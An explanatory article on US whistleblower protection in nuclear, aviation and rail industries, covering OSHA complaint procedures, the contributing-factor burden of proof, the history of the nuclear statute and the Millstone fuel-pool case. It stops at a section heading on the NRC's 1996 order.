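# Whistleblower protection in nuclear power, aviation and other safety-critical industries

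## What these laws protect and how a complaint proceeds

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to punish workers who report dangers or breaches of law. In the United States, Congress protected nuclear workers in 1978 and later passed separate but similar statutes for trucking, aviation, pipelines, railways, consumer products and food. Most complaints go to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a Labor Department agency. It enforces the whistleblower provisions of 25 federal statutes, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *National Whistleblower Day Highlights Worker Protections Against Retaliation* (2026). European aviation law protects people who report safety incidents, including their own mistakes.

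The American statutes share a procedure and much of their vocabulary, but they differ in a way that can decide a case. Some protect a worker who reports a danger, while others, on their wording, protect only a worker who reports that someone may have broken a rule.

### Why regulators depend on workers

Safety agencies oversee many sites. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, regulated 93 operating power reactors and roughly 2,200 licensees that use nuclear materials for research, medicine or industry, according to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Energy Reorganization Act (ERA) Whistleblower Protection Provision*. Agency inspectors see a sample of the work and read the company's records of the rest, but a plant engineer may watch one pump's test readings drift for months, and a track inspector may walk the same bridge every week.

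OSHA's *Investigator’s Desk Aid to the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform* (2026) gives the example of a pilot who heard from a member of an earlier crew that the airplane had probably flown through severe turbulence that day. The pilot entered the suspicion in the logbook and refused to fly until the airline carried out the mandatory inspection. Before that entry, only the crews knew there was anything to inspect. OSHA also includes falsified records and instructions not to write up defects among the complaints that aviation workers may bring. A federal inspector who reads such records finds nothing wrong, but the mechanic who received the instruction knows that a defect was left out.

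Workers who report safety problems take a personal risk, mostly for the benefit of passengers, neighbors or co-workers. Their colleagues judge that risk by what happened to the last person who took it. They see a firing the same week, but any order reversing it may take years. One firing can therefore silence a whole department, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Whistleblowers Blog's *my comments to osha for the march 4 osha listens meeting* quotes a 1987 order in a nuclear case, in which the Secretary of Labor wrote that employees "must feel secure" that acting on public safety will not endanger their present or future jobs.

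### The basic terms

OSHA's fact sheet for railroad workers defines retaliation as an adverse action against an employee because of protected activity.

An adverse action is anything that might dissuade a reasonable employee from making a report. Firing and demotion qualify, and the loss of overtime or a promotion can too. The definition reflects the concern that retaliation will keep workers silent.

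Protected activity means the reports, refusals and testimony for which a statute forbids retaliation. Reports usually count whether they go to a manager or to the government, but refusals to work are protected more narrowly. Under the rail statute, as set out in OSHA's *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)*, a worker who refuses because of a dangerous condition is protected only if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury, no reasonable alternative, and no time to remove the danger another way. The worker must also warn the railroad first where possible. The act also protects people who reported nothing if the employer punished them because it thought they had.

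The rail statute protects reports of violations and reports of hazards in separate clauses. If a track inspector tells her manager that the railroad skipped an inspection required by federal rules, she is reporting a violation. If she reports that the design of a new rail joint lets its bolts work loose in cold weather, and no rule covers the design, she is reporting a hazard. The aviation statute covers information about a "violation or alleged violation" of a federal aviation safety requirement, so a mechanic with a similar worry about a part must at least reasonably believe that the problem violates some federal requirement.

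Reasonable belief has a subjective part, that the worker actually believes there is a violation or hazard, and an objective part, that a reasonable person with the same training and experience could believe it too. A worker who meets both parts is protected even if the belief turns out to be wrong. OSHA gives the example of a machinist at a maker of pumps and valves for nuclear plants, who told colleagues in quality control that certain parts were defective. Tests found the parts sound, but the complaints still counted as protected activity.

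New facts can end a reasonable belief, however. In another of the agency's examples, a nuclear worker refuses to continue a job without a dust mask after learning that the previous shift wore them. The law protects his refusal at first. Then a foreman samples the air, finds no detectable contamination and explains the result. To keep that protection if he still refuses, the worker needs reasons to doubt the test, based on his own expertise or knowledge. A veteran who deals with NRC inspectors every week may also have to meet a stricter standard than a junior technician.

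A report must also be specific enough for someone to investigate. The worker does not have to name the rule at stake, but a janitor who refuses to enter part of a nuclear plant and will only say that it "just isn't safe" has probably not been specific enough.

### Section 11(c), the baseline

Workers in most private workplaces have an older and weaker protection. Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 forbids employers to punish employees for complaints about workplace safety and health (OSHA, *Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act), Section 11(c)*). The worker has 30 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor, who investigates and is supposed to report a conclusion within 90 days. If the investigation shows a violation, the Secretary must sue the employer in federal court. OSH Law Project's *Retaliation Toolkit* (2024) explains that workers also have a limited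 right under the act to refuse unreasonably dangerous assignments, but they must usually first ask the employer to correct the danger if possible.

The section does not let the worker sue. The worker may complain to the Labor Department, which alone decides whether to go to court. The federal appeals court in Washington confirmed this in 2017, in *Johnson v. Interstate Management Co.*, according to a summary by the law firm Paley Rothman. If the department rejects the complaint, the worker has 15 days to ask OSHA to review the decision and cannot appeal to a court under this section.

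The industry statutes improve on almost every part of this arrangement, though unevenly. The comparison below uses OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2024).

| | Section 11(c) | Nuclear | Aviation | Rail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to file | 30 | 180 | 90 | 180 |
| Link between report and punishment | Employer would not have acted but for the report | Report contributed | Report contributed | Report contributed |
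| Worker's own suit if the department is slow | No | After 365 days | No | After 210 days |
| OSHA can order the worker back during an appeal | No, only a court can | No | Yes | Yes |
| Punitive damages | Yes | No | No | Up to $250,000 |

### One worker's complaint

The inspector with the rail joint, here named Ruth Haldane, is fictional, but the steps and time limits in her case are those of the rail statute. In January 2026 she emails her manager that the bolts are working loose. On March 2 the railroad fires her, giving late paperwork as the reason.

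Haldane spends two months looking for work and contacts OSHA on May 1. Under section 11(c) her deadline would have been April 1, but the rail statute gives her until August 29. She can complain by telephone or in writing, in any language, and no form is necessary. OSHA first checks whether her account, if true, would show the four elements of retaliation: she engaged in protected activity, the railroad knew or suspected it, she suffered an adverse action, and the circumstances suggest that the activity and the action are connected. If one is missing, OSHA dismisses the complaint, and she can ask for a hearing.

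Otherwise the agency asks the railroad for a written statement of its position and investigates. According to the law firm Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, the usual steps include a rebuttal from the worker, interviews with managers and co-workers, a document review and sometimes mediation. If Haldane and the railroad settle at this stage, OSHA has to approve the terms. The statutory period for a rail investigation is 60 days, which in her case ends on June 30. After that she may ask the agency to stop investigating and issue findings based on the evidence it has.

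OSHA might not handle these complaints in future. The industry statutes direct complaints to the Secretary of Labor, and Bloomberg Law's *Trump's DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* cites labor attorneys who say the Secretary may hand them to another office. The fiscal 2027 budget request proposed doing so. According to Conn Maciel Carey, OSHA would keep section 11(c), and a new Office of Civil Rights would take over the other statutes and 38 of OSHA's 114 whistleblower staff.

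If OSHA finds reasonable cause to believe that the railroad retaliated, which practitioners call a merit finding, it orders the railroad to reinstate Haldane and pay her. Either side then has 30 days to object. If neither does, the findings become final and no court can review them. If the railroad objects, it does not have to pay her yet, but the reinstatement order is not automatically suspended. This preliminary reinstatement matters because a worker can run out of savings before an appeal ends.

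The objection sends the case to a Labor Department administrative law judge, who starts afresh. Both sides demand documents from each other and call witnesses. OSHA's file does not automatically become evidence, and the agency usually stays out of the hearing, so Haldane has to prove her case herself or through a lawyer she finds. The employer can therefore contest a merit finding from the beginning. Union Pacific recently contested a finding in favor of a yardman in North Little Rock, Arkansas. He had warned managers about nearby lightning, cited federal safety guidance and stopped work until conditions improved. The railroad removed him from service within minutes and later dismissed him, accusing him of insubordination. *OSHA Finds Railroad Retaliated Over Lightning Concerns* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) reported in October 2026 that OSHA had ordered the company to pay at least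 $304,869 and that the company had asked for a hearing.

Whoever loses before the judge may appeal to the Administrative Review Board, a Labor Department body that can accept or decline the case. The Secretary of Labor can choose to review the Board's decision. After that, the losing side has 60 days to petition a federal court of appeals.

Haldane can also take her claim to a federal district court if the department has reached no final decision by November 27, 210 days after she filed, and she has not caused the delay in bad faith. Lawyers call this the kick-out. The court considers the case from scratch, and either side can ask for a jury. She can move the case even while a judge or the Board has it, because the department's decision is not yet final. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, reported in *Whistleblower Protection Program* (2009) that the judges took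 an average of about nine months on cases they closed in fiscal 2007, and that the Board took from 30 days to more than five years. At that pace, the hearing stage alone would normally take longer than 210 days.

An aviation worker has no kick-out and must stay with the department to the end. A nuclear worker can leave after a year.

### The two-step test of proof

Employers rarely write down that they fired someone for a safety report. They usually document another reason, which is sometimes partly true. Haldane, for example, did file some inspection reports late. The industry statutes therefore split the burden of proof between employee and employer, a method Congress wrote into the nuclear law in 1992 and later industry laws adopted.

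Haldane must first show that her email about the joint was a contributing factor in the firing, which means that it affected the decision in any way, alone or together with other causes. The firing came soon after the email, she has a message in which her manager complains that she "keeps stopping trains," and she knows of two other inspectors with late paperwork who got only warnings. OSHA tells its investigators to look for such evidence of close timing, hostility to the report, and harsher treatment than others received.

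The railroad must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Showing that it could have fired her, or that late paperwork breaks company policy, is not enough. Its case would be much stronger if it had dismissed every inspector with a similar record over the past five years, or if a manager had drafted the dismissal letter before her email arrived. Its defense is hard to sustain because the two inspectors got warnings instead.

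The rail statute and section 11(c) can lead to different results when the evidence is mixed. Suppose a judge concludes that the email played some part, but also that there was a 60 percent chance the railroad would have fired Haldane over the paperwork alone. (Courts do not attach numbers to these standards; the figure is only for illustration.) She loses under section 11(c), because she has to prove that she would not have been fired without the report, and she probably would have been. She wins under the rail statute, because the report contributed to the firing and a 60 percent chance falls well short of clear and convincing evidence that the railroad would have fired her anyway. The rail statute's test thus puts most of the uncertainty about the employer's motives on the employer, who knows most about them. Courts spent years considering how small a contribution is enough and whether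 the worker must also prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

Under the nuclear and aviation laws, an employee who deliberately breaks a safety requirement without direction from the employer loses protection, even if the same employee also reported a problem.

### What a worker can win

If Haldane prevails, she gets her job back with the seniority she would have had, her lost pay with interest, compensation for other harm the firing caused, and legal costs, including reasonable attorney fees. The railroad may also have to pay punitive damages of up to $250,000. An order can also require changes to personnel records, as in the lightning case, where Union Pacific must remove references to the incident from the yardman's records. In other cases an employer may have to give a neutral reference. The US Department of Labor's *US Labor Department finds Union Pacific Railroad wrongly terminated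 employee for reporting* describes an order that combined most of these remedies for a conductor whom Union Pacific fired after he reported an injury and sought medical care.

All 25 statutes provide for reinstatement, back pay and compensatory damages. Only nine allow punitive damages, and the nuclear and aviation laws do not. In nuclear cases, an employer's objection suspends OSHA's whole order, including reinstatement. The worker can get a preliminary reinstatement order only after a judge holds a hearing and recommends a decision in the worker's favor.

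### Who judges the danger

These steps do not fix the rail joint. The Labor Department decides why the railroad fired Haldane, and for that purpose it considers only whether her belief about the joint was honest and reasonable. The Federal Railroad Administration handles the safety of the joint itself, just as the NRC handles reactor hazards and the Federal Aviation Administration handles aircraft hazards. If Haldane wants federal engineers to look at the bolts, the surest way is to report them to the Federal Railroad Administration as well.

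The split is clearest in nuclear law, because the NRC and the Labor Department can both investigate the same firing. The NRC can fine a licensee that punishes a worker, suspend or revoke its license, or refer the case for criminal prosecution. But as OSHA warns in its nuclear guide, only the Labor Department can order reinstatement or back pay.

Congress also saw that a weak employment case might discredit a sound safety warning. A worker who complained about a defective valve may lose his case because he missed the filing deadline or because the employer proved that it would have fired him anyway. The statute, as given in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, therefore forbids the NRC from delaying action on an alleged "substantial safety hazard" because a retaliation case is pending. When the NRC decides whether the hazard exists, it must also disregard any Labor Department finding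 that no retaliation occurred.

Those provisions depend on a hazard. But the same statute's list of protected acts begins with telling the employer of an "alleged violation" and does not include the word "hazard." OSHA covers reports of hazards through the last item on the list, which protects taking part in "any other action to carry out the purposes" of the nuclear safety laws. On that reading, a nuclear engineer who reports a dangerous design that breaks no rule is also protected.

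## The first nuclear whistleblower law, 1978 to 1992

Congress protected nuclear whistleblowers in November 1978, when it added section 210 to the Energy Reorganization Act, the 1974 law that had created the NRC. The House bill had no similar provision, and the conference committee accepted the Senate's text.

The senators borrowed most of the section from earlier laws. Their committee's report, which the Tenth Circuit quoted in *Kansas Gas & Electric Company v. Brock* (1985), described it as "substantially identical" to clauses in the Clean Air Act and the Federal Water Pollution Control Act. Those clauses followed the National Labor Relations Act, which protects union activity, and a 1969 safety law for coal mines. The committee expected employees and union officials to help ensure that employers did not violate the Atomic Energy Act.

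Karen Silkwood was the best-known nuclear whistleblower of the 1970s, but her influence on the 1978 law is unclear. She worked at a Kerr-McGee plutonium plant in Oklahoma and died in a car crash in 1974 on her way to meet a reporter. Some legislators may have had her in mind, but the passages of the Senate report that courts later quoted do not mention her. Neither did the three appeals courts that examined the law's origins in the 1980s. She did influence whistleblower law through a suit over her contamination, in which the Supreme Court decided in 1984 that state law could allow punitive damages for radiation injuries. Six years later, that ruling helped a laboratory technician named Vera English.

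### The original text

Section 210 applied to NRC licensees, license applicants, and the contractors and subcontractors of both. They could not fire or otherwise discriminate against an employee for starting a proceeding under the nuclear safety laws, testifying in one, or assisting or participating in one "or in any other action to carry out the purposes" of those laws. The list did not mention complaints to a manager, dangers, or refusals to work.

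A worker had 30 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor. The Secretary had 30 days to investigate and 90 days to issue an order, and could award reinstatement, back pay, compensatory damages and legal costs. Punitive damages were available only if the Secretary went to a district court to enforce an order. Six other federal whistleblower laws at the time had the same 30-day filing limit, according to the Department of Justice's brief in *Vera M. English, Petitioner v. General Electric Company*.

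### Workers who told only their employer

The wording soon caused trouble for quality inspectors. NRC rules require a company that builds or runs a reactor to have these inspectors and to give them enough independence to identify bad work. The inspectors report to their own superiors, and the NRC can audit the paperwork later.

*Catawba Nuclear Station* (Hayes, 1984) describes an investigation by Hayes's NRC office at Duke Power's plant in South Carolina. Investigators interviewed 33 people and found several incidents of harassment and intimidation of welding inspectors, but found no sign that any inspector had accepted unsatisfactory work as a result. Several inspectors felt that the company favored construction over quality control when the two disagreed.

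Three federal appeals courts ruled within about eighteen months on whether inspectors fired over internal reports had taken part in a "proceeding" or "other action" under the nuclear laws. Each court's rulings bind only in the group of states it covers.

Robert Mackowiak inspected welds for University Nuclear Systems, a subcontractor at a plant under construction in Richland, Washington. In September 1981 he and his wife, also an inspector there, told NRC investigators about quality problems. On October 22, the day the investigators discussed the allegations with the company, managers gave him a written warning about his attitude and moved him to another shift. In December he filed an internal memo about possibly falsified records, and the NRC later found noncompliance in that area. The company had to cut staff in January 1982, and the union contract favored senior workers when ability was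 about equal. Managers dismissed him after deciding that his attitude made him inferior to inspectors with less seniority. They never disputed his skill, and the written warning had called him a good inspector.

The Secretary of Labor concluded that section 210 protected Mackowiak's internal complaints as well as his talks with the NRC, and so did not decide whether the managers were reacting to those talks. In *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems, Inc* (1984), the Ninth Circuit agreed that internal complaints were protected. It followed *Phillips*, a 1974 case under the coal mine law, in which a miner's warning to his foreman had counted as the start of a proceeding. The judges thought the argument was stronger for nuclear inspectors, because inspectors have a duty to enforce NRC regulations and so everything they do happens, "in a real sense," in an NRC proceeding. The company objected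 that it would have to keep "abrasive, insolent, and arrogant" inspectors. The court answered that a contractor may dismiss an inspector for other reasons, but not for doing the job too well.

Less than six months later the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reached the opposite result in *Brown & Root v. Donovan*. Charles Atchison was an inspector for Brown & Root, the prime contractor at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas. In the spring of 1982 he wrote three reports of nonconforming work. The first concerned welds outside his assignment, and a reinspection confirmed some of the defects. He left a draft of the third on a superior's desk with a note that managers read as an attempt to bargain for a promotion. The company fired him because he refused "to limit his scope of responsibility."

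The Labor Department judge found that Atchison had lied on his job application, and she refused to believe anything he said without independent support. She nevertheless concluded that he had filed the reports in good faith and that the company had fired him for filing them. The Secretary upheld the award, but without reinstatement.

The Fifth Circuit threw it out, reasoning that "any other action" ended a list of legal proceedings and so meant something similar to a proceeding. The judges also pointed to the mine law, which Congress had rewritten in 1977 to protect a miner who tells the operator of an "alleged danger or safety or health violation." Congress passed section 210 a year later without such words. Nuclear company officers already had a legal duty to report safety defects to the NRC or face civil penalties. The court read section 210 as meant for the employee who goes to the government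 when those officers fail to.

The Fifth Circuit also rejected the Secretary's reading because it would protect too many people. If an internal report counted because it served plant safety, the judges wrote, the law would also protect every engineer and architect who disagreed with the employer about a design. But such disagreements are often how hazards that break no rule first come to light. The ruling also meant that inspectors had to contact the government to be sure of protection, even though their employer could usually repair the weld sooner.

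The Tenth Circuit considered the case of James Wells, a quality inspector at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas. In June 1983 he reported safety problems, and the same day his superiors told him he was fired for not getting along with co-workers. He protested, and they took him back. In August he filed another report. His supervisor then gave him 48 hours to document some of his qualifications, and the company fired him when he could not. He produced the papers within two weeks, but the company refused to rehire him. It had not dismissed other employees in similar jobs whose backgrounds it had trouble verifying.

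The Tenth Circuit accepted that the wording allowed both readings, so it looked at the legislative history. Section 210 was modeled on the mine law as it stood before 1977, which courts had already read to protect miners who complained only to their employer. The Senate report on the 1977 rewrite cited one of those decisions, *Phillips*, with approval. The court concluded that Congress had changed the mine law's wording to preserve this protection, so the absence of the new wording from section 210 proved little. It also gave weight to an NRC rule that protected workers even when no formal proceeding followed.

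The Tenth Circuit had the stronger argument about history, but the Fifth Circuit's reading of the words is harder to rebut, because people do not normally describe writing a memo to a supervisor as participating in an action.

Kansas Gas & Electric asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter, but in June 1986 the Court declined to hear *Kansas Gas and Elec. Co. v. Brock* (1986). Three justices dissented, noting that the issue had come up in at least five appellate decisions in four years. *Nunn v Duke Power* (1987), a later Labor Department decision, shows that the Secretary of Labor had treated purely internal quality reports as protected since 1983. In the Fifth Circuit's states, however, a company could still get an award based on such reports overturned.

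### Vera English and the state courts

English worked from 1972 to 1984 as a technician at General Electric's nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. In February 1984 she complained to the company and the NRC that co-workers were not cleaning up radioactive spills. When nothing changed, she used red tape to mark spots of uranium that an earlier shift had left on a table, and did not clean them up. Days later she showed her supervisor that the spots were still there. The company halted work to clean the laboratory, charged her with knowingly failing to clean up contamination and moved her to other work. On May 15 it told her that its decision was final and that she would lose her job unless she found a position away from nuclear materials. She lost her job at the end of July.

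She filed her federal complaint on August 24. A Labor Department judge found that General Electric had retaliated, but the Secretary dismissed the case as late because the 30-day filing period had started with the notice of May 15. That period ended while she was still on the payroll. She then sued under state law for intentional infliction of emotional distress, alleging among other things that the company had removed her from the laboratory under guard and isolated her from co-workers even at lunch. The lower courts held that section 210 barred the suit.

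A unanimous Supreme Court reversed the lower courts in *English v. General Electric Co* (1990). The company argued that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. The justices agreed in general, but held that a state law intrudes on that field only if it has a direct and substantial effect on decisions about radiation safety. They relied on the Silkwood ruling, reasoning that if a state could award punitive damages for radiation injuries, it made little sense to forbid a suit over retaliation, which affects safety decisions less.

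General Electric also argued that the suit conflicted with particular parts of section 210. One part denied protection to employees who deliberately cause a safety violation. The Court replied that this limited only the federal remedy, and that the department's judge had cleared English of a deliberate violation anyway. It added that the lack of punitive damages in ordinary section 210 cases did not mean states could not award them. The hardest argument to answer was that workers who could sue in state court after the federal filing limit might skip the federal process, so the government would not learn of some violations. The Court thought this too speculative, since many if not most retaliation cases begin with a complaint to a federal agency. English had made such a complaint, but Wells was fired over internal reports.

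The decision mattered financially because punitive damages are often the largest part of a successful state suit, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Whistle-Blowers Still Can Sue, Justices Rule*. But workers still depended on their own state's law. English had also claimed wrongful discharge, and the trial court had found that North Carolina law did not support that claim on the facts of her case.

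### The 1992 amendments

Congress rewrote the section in an energy bill that President George H. W. Bush signed on October 24, 1992. The Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* (1992), a markup by the staff of the department's judges, shows the changes clause by clause.

The new number, 211, corrected a duplication, because Congress had already added a section 210 to the same act in December 1977, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Employee protection*. That earlier section required the NRC to plan for "unresolved safety issues" in reactors.

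The list of protected acts now began with notifying the employer of an "alleged violation" of the nuclear laws, which overrode the Fifth Circuit's position on cases like Atchison's. A second new item protected workers who refused to take part in a practice that those laws made unlawful, provided they had told the employer what was illegal about it. A third covered testimony before Congress or in any federal or state proceeding about a provision, or proposed provision, of the nuclear laws. The three original items stayed at the end of the list.

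The filing period grew from 30 to 180 days. A House committee had wanted a year. English had filed 101 days after her notice, so her complaint would have been on time under the new limit.

Congress also changed the burden of proof, partly to replace the test that the Ninth Circuit had applied to Mackowiak. Under that test, which came from a 1977 Supreme Court case about a teacher, the worker had to show that the report was a motivating factor in the firing. The employer then had to show only that it would more likely than not have fired the worker anyway. Mackowiak had irritated managers partly by doing his duty and partly in other ways, such as shutting down a tool crib without authority, and the Ninth Circuit sent his case back because nobody had separated the two. After 1992 a worker like him had to prove only that the report was a contributing factor, and the company needed clear and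 convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway.

The amendments also use the same standards to decide which complaints are investigated. They introduced the initial check on the worker's account, and they forbid an investigation if the employer already has clear and convincing evidence for its defense. Representative Ford of Michigan told the House that this would screen out frivolous claims.

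Ford also described the case of Carolyn Larry, a constituent who had complained against Detroit Edison. A judge ruled for her in October 1986, but the Secretary did not order relief until June 1991. The amendments therefore created the preliminary reinstatement order that follows a judge's recommendation. It includes back pay, but compensatory damages can be awarded only in the final order.

Other changes extended the law to many contractors of the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons plants, and required employers to post the section at work. Another clause preserved workers' rights under other federal and state laws. The Tenth Circuit had held, even after *English*, that section 210 barred recovery on a state retaliation claim, and the department's staff thought the clause arguably overrode that ruling.

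Finally, the NRC could no longer postpone action on an alleged safety hazard because a retaliation case was pending. In 1982 the NRC and the Labor Department had agreed to share information, and the Labor Department had promised to tell the NRC of every complaint and hearing. The amendments made the NRC's part of this arrangement a duty to act, and placed the same duty on the Energy Department.

### The 2005 additions

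In August 2005 Congress made the NRC, its contractors and the Energy Department subject to Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act as employers. It also let nuclear workers take their complaints to federal court if the Labor Department had not issued a final decision within a year. The House committee had proposed a similar right in 1992, after only 120 days. The 2005 clause does not mention juries, and a later case from the Hanford nuclear site tested whether workers could have a jury trial.

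### Hazards that break no rule

Congress did not change the list of protected acts in 2005, so the 1978 and 1992 wording still applies to a worker who reports a danger that no rule forbids.

Employers can make a good textual case against such a worker. The 1992 items on internal reports and refusals both require illegality. Congress had used "danger" in the mine law and "hazard" elsewhere in the 1992 amendments, so it could have put either word in the list. The First Circuit held in 1989 that whistleblowing concerns departures from safety standards, not the standards themselves, according to a summary in the Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*.

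The worker's best answer is the clause about the NRC's duty to act. It refers to a retaliation complaint "arising from" an allegation of a substantial safety hazard, which makes sense only if an employee punished for alleging a hazard can sometimes bring such a complaint. The old section on unresolved safety issues also supports the worker, because it shows that the act's purposes include problems that existing rules have not settled. *Phillips*, the mining case behind the early rulings, also involved a warning about possible dangers.

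Protection also depends on where the worker takes the concern. An engineer who petitions the NRC for a new requirement starts a proceeding, and one who testifies to Congress for a proposed provision fits the 1992 wording, even if the plant complies with every existing rule. An engineer who tells only a manager has to rely on the catch-all phrase at the end of the list, over which the appeals courts split. The 1992 amendments expressly settled that dispute only for reports of alleged violations.

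The Labor Department has read the section generously. The protected-activity chapter of the *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* quotes *Williams v. Mason & Hanger*, a 2002 ruling on workers who handled nuclear weapons. The Administrative Review Board held that workers need not cite a rule or prove a violation if they reasonably believe that compliance with "applicable nuclear safety standards is in question." This protects a technician who suspects a problem but cannot name the regulation. It does less for an engineer who concedes that a design meets every standard but still thinks it dangerous. That engineer would have to persuade the Board or a court that the catch-all covers as much as OSHA says it does.

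## The Millstone crisis and the NRC's 1996 order

In March 1992, seven months before Congress strengthened the nuclear whistleblower law, George Galatis was an engineer at Northeast Utilities, whose subsidiary ran three reactors at the Millstone station in Waterford, Connecticut. He needed a replacement part for the system that cooled used fuel at Unit 1, and before ordering it he had to know how much heat the fuel gave off. According to Time's *Nuclear Warriors*, he checked the plant's safety report and found no heat calculation for the way Millstone actually refueled.

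By the end of 1996 all three reactors were shut down, and the NRC would not let any of them restart until the company had a plan to protect employees who raised safety concerns.

### Hot fuel in the pool

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, though at a declining rate. At each refueling, about every 18 months, workers at Unit 1 moved fuel from the reactor into a deep pool of water that already held thousands of older rods. If the pool's cooling system failed, the water could boil and fill the plant with radioactive steam. Galatis feared that the backup systems could not cool a whole core of hot fuel.

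The safety report described two cases. Normally, workers would move about a third of the core to the pool, starting 150 hours after shutdown, and the pool's own heat exchangers could handle that load. In an "abnormal" case, they would move the whole core after 250 hours, and a second system that cools the reactor during shutdowns would help cool the pool.

Workers in fact routinely moved the whole core, and they started early. In ten refuelings between 1974 and 1991 they began before 250 hours had passed, and in seven of those before 150, according to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999). *Time* reported that they sometimes started after only 65 hours, and that the shortcuts saved about two weeks per refueling when Northeast was paying $500,000 a day for replacement power. At that rate, the savings were roughly $7 million per refueling.

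Eric DeBarba, a Northeast vice president, told Time that Galatis's calculations were too conservative and that there would be plenty of time to correct any problem. The NRC later agreed in part, finding that the early offloads had no actual safety consequences because the two cooling systems together could always remove the heat and the water never exceeded its temperature limit. But in most of those refuelings the heat exceeded what the pool's own heat exchangers could remove, and the company ran the two systems together without written procedures or an analysis of the shorter waiting times.

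The best-known part of the allegation, that Millstone routinely moved the full core, was not a violation. The safety report classed full-core offloads as abnormal but did not commit the company to doing them rarely. Northeast had told NRC staff about the practice in 1988, and the agency encouraged it because it reduced other risks during a shutdown. The violations were starting offloads too early, missing procedures and two incomplete submissions to the NRC. The agency did not separate the lawful and unlawful parts of the practice until 1999. Galatis could hardly have made that distinction in 1992, but he needed only a reasonable belief that there was a violation to be protected.

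### Galatis and his colleagues

In a June 1992 memo, Galatis called the fuel pool a license violation and said some of its cooling pipes could not withstand an earthquake. A fellow engineer, George Betancourt, had warned him that reporting the problem to the NRC would make him "dogmeat," but supported him in writing. Time reported that supervisors denied the problem for 18 months and that consultants the company had hired to prove Galatis wrong agreed with him. In October 1993 the company told the NRC that the pool's cooling might have been inadequate, but it left out the dates of the seven earliest offloads. The NRC treated the matter as a minor violation.

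Galatis went to the NRC himself in April 1994. According to Time, his performance rating then fell, the company sent his personnel file to its lawyers, and DeBarba offered to move him out of the nuclear group. DeBarba said he knew of no harassment. An NRC investigator discussed the allegations with Northeast, a breach of confidentiality that the agency called inadvertent. Betancourt told Time that less than a week after he gave an NRC inspector evidence supporting Galatis, a human-resources officer told him he was not a team player and went through the company's termination policies. The officer called his account slanted.

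Co-workers left the table when Galatis sat down to lunch, and some spread a rumor that he was an alcoholic, according to Christianity Today's *A Cry in the Nuclear Wilderness*. A judge can order a company to correct an evaluation but cannot stop colleagues from shunning someone. Galatis left in 1996 with a severance agreement and later entered a seminary. Donald Del Core, an instrument technician the company fired in 1991, received a settlement but never worked in the nuclear industry again, despite more than 250 job applications. Paul Blanch, another Millstone whistleblower, was back at Northeast by 1998, according to a note by IRE, a journalists' association, on a Wall Street Journal story.

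In August 1995 Galatis and a citizens' group, We the People, petitioned the NRC to suspend Unit 1's license and reject an amendment that would make full-core offloads a normal procedure. *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1* (Taylor, 1996) reported that the staff approved the amendment on November 9, 1995, after checking the plant's cooling analysis and equipment changes. The NRC announced new safeguards with the approval (NRC, 1995). It held that the request to reject the amendment fell outside the petition procedure. In December 1996, when Unit 1 had been shut down for more than a year, the agency partly granted three other requests (Federal Register, 1997).

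### The regulator's own failures

The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency itself, examined the offloads and issued a report in December 1995 that the NRC lists as *NRC Failure to Adequately Regulate*. Regional staff had known that Millstone moved the whole core but told investigators they had not realized that this was inconsistent with the normal case in the safety report. Headquarters staff had chances to evaluate the practice and did not take them. In a letter to Senator Joseph Lieberman, Chairman Shirley Ann Jackson wrote that the inspector general had found no evidence that the staff had conspired with the company (NRC, 1995).

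The NRC's resident inspectors, who work at the plant, had received no plant-specific briefing. They often assumed that full-core offloads were authorized because they had seen them elsewhere, according to a letter from Representative Sam Gejdenson (1996). Jackson told Time, "The ball got dropped."

### Three reactors shut down

Unit 1 had stopped for a planned refueling on November 4, 1995. In December the NRC required the company to explain, before restarting, how it would operate the unit within its license. In January 1996 the agency put all three units on its watch list of troubled plants. According to Callan's *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (1998), Northeast shut Unit 2 on February 20 because debris could have plugged valves in an emergency cooling system. It shut Unit 3 on March 30 over valves that did not meet NRC requirements. Neither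 fault concerned the fuel pool. In June the NRC moved the station to the list's most severe category, so no unit could restart without a vote by the agency's commissioners.

Time put Galatis on its cover on March 4, 1996, and the story brought national attention. By then, Millstone was on the NRC's watch list, Unit 1 had shut down, and the NRC had started reviewing how it and the company had treated the plant's whistleblowers.

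### The independent review group

The Millstone Independent Review Group, which the NRC formed in December 1995, looked back over ten years and studied selected cases in depth. Its findings, published in October (NRC, 1996), were that the great majority of the employees' concerns had little safety significance. Many others involved potentially important faults in procedures, equipment tagging or quality assurance, and a few had real safety significance. Workers cannot always tell in advance whether a concern is serious, so a company that punishes people for minor reports is likely to miss some serious ones.

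The group named seven root causes at Northeast. The company did not resolve problems effectively or measure whether it had. Managers were insensitive to employees' needs and reluctant to admit mistakes, and their style gave little support to people who raised concerns. Communication and teamwork were poor, and there was too little accountability. The company's program for receiving nuclear safety concerns was ineffective. Management already knew about these problems. An internal task group had described the lack of trust in August 1991, and reviews in 1995 and 1996 made many of the same points.

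The group found six problems with the NRC's own handling of allegations. Staff were not sensitive or responsive enough to people who made allegations, and they did not follow up discrimination claims adequately. Enforcement was unclear, and inspectors lacked good ways to judge whether workers felt free to speak up. Dealings with the Labor Department were cumbersome, and the agency ran its allegation program poorly. The group thought several of these problems reflected an attitude that allegations were a burden that took time from more important work. It also thought the staff had underestimated the chilling effect at Millstone.

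### The order of October 24, 1996

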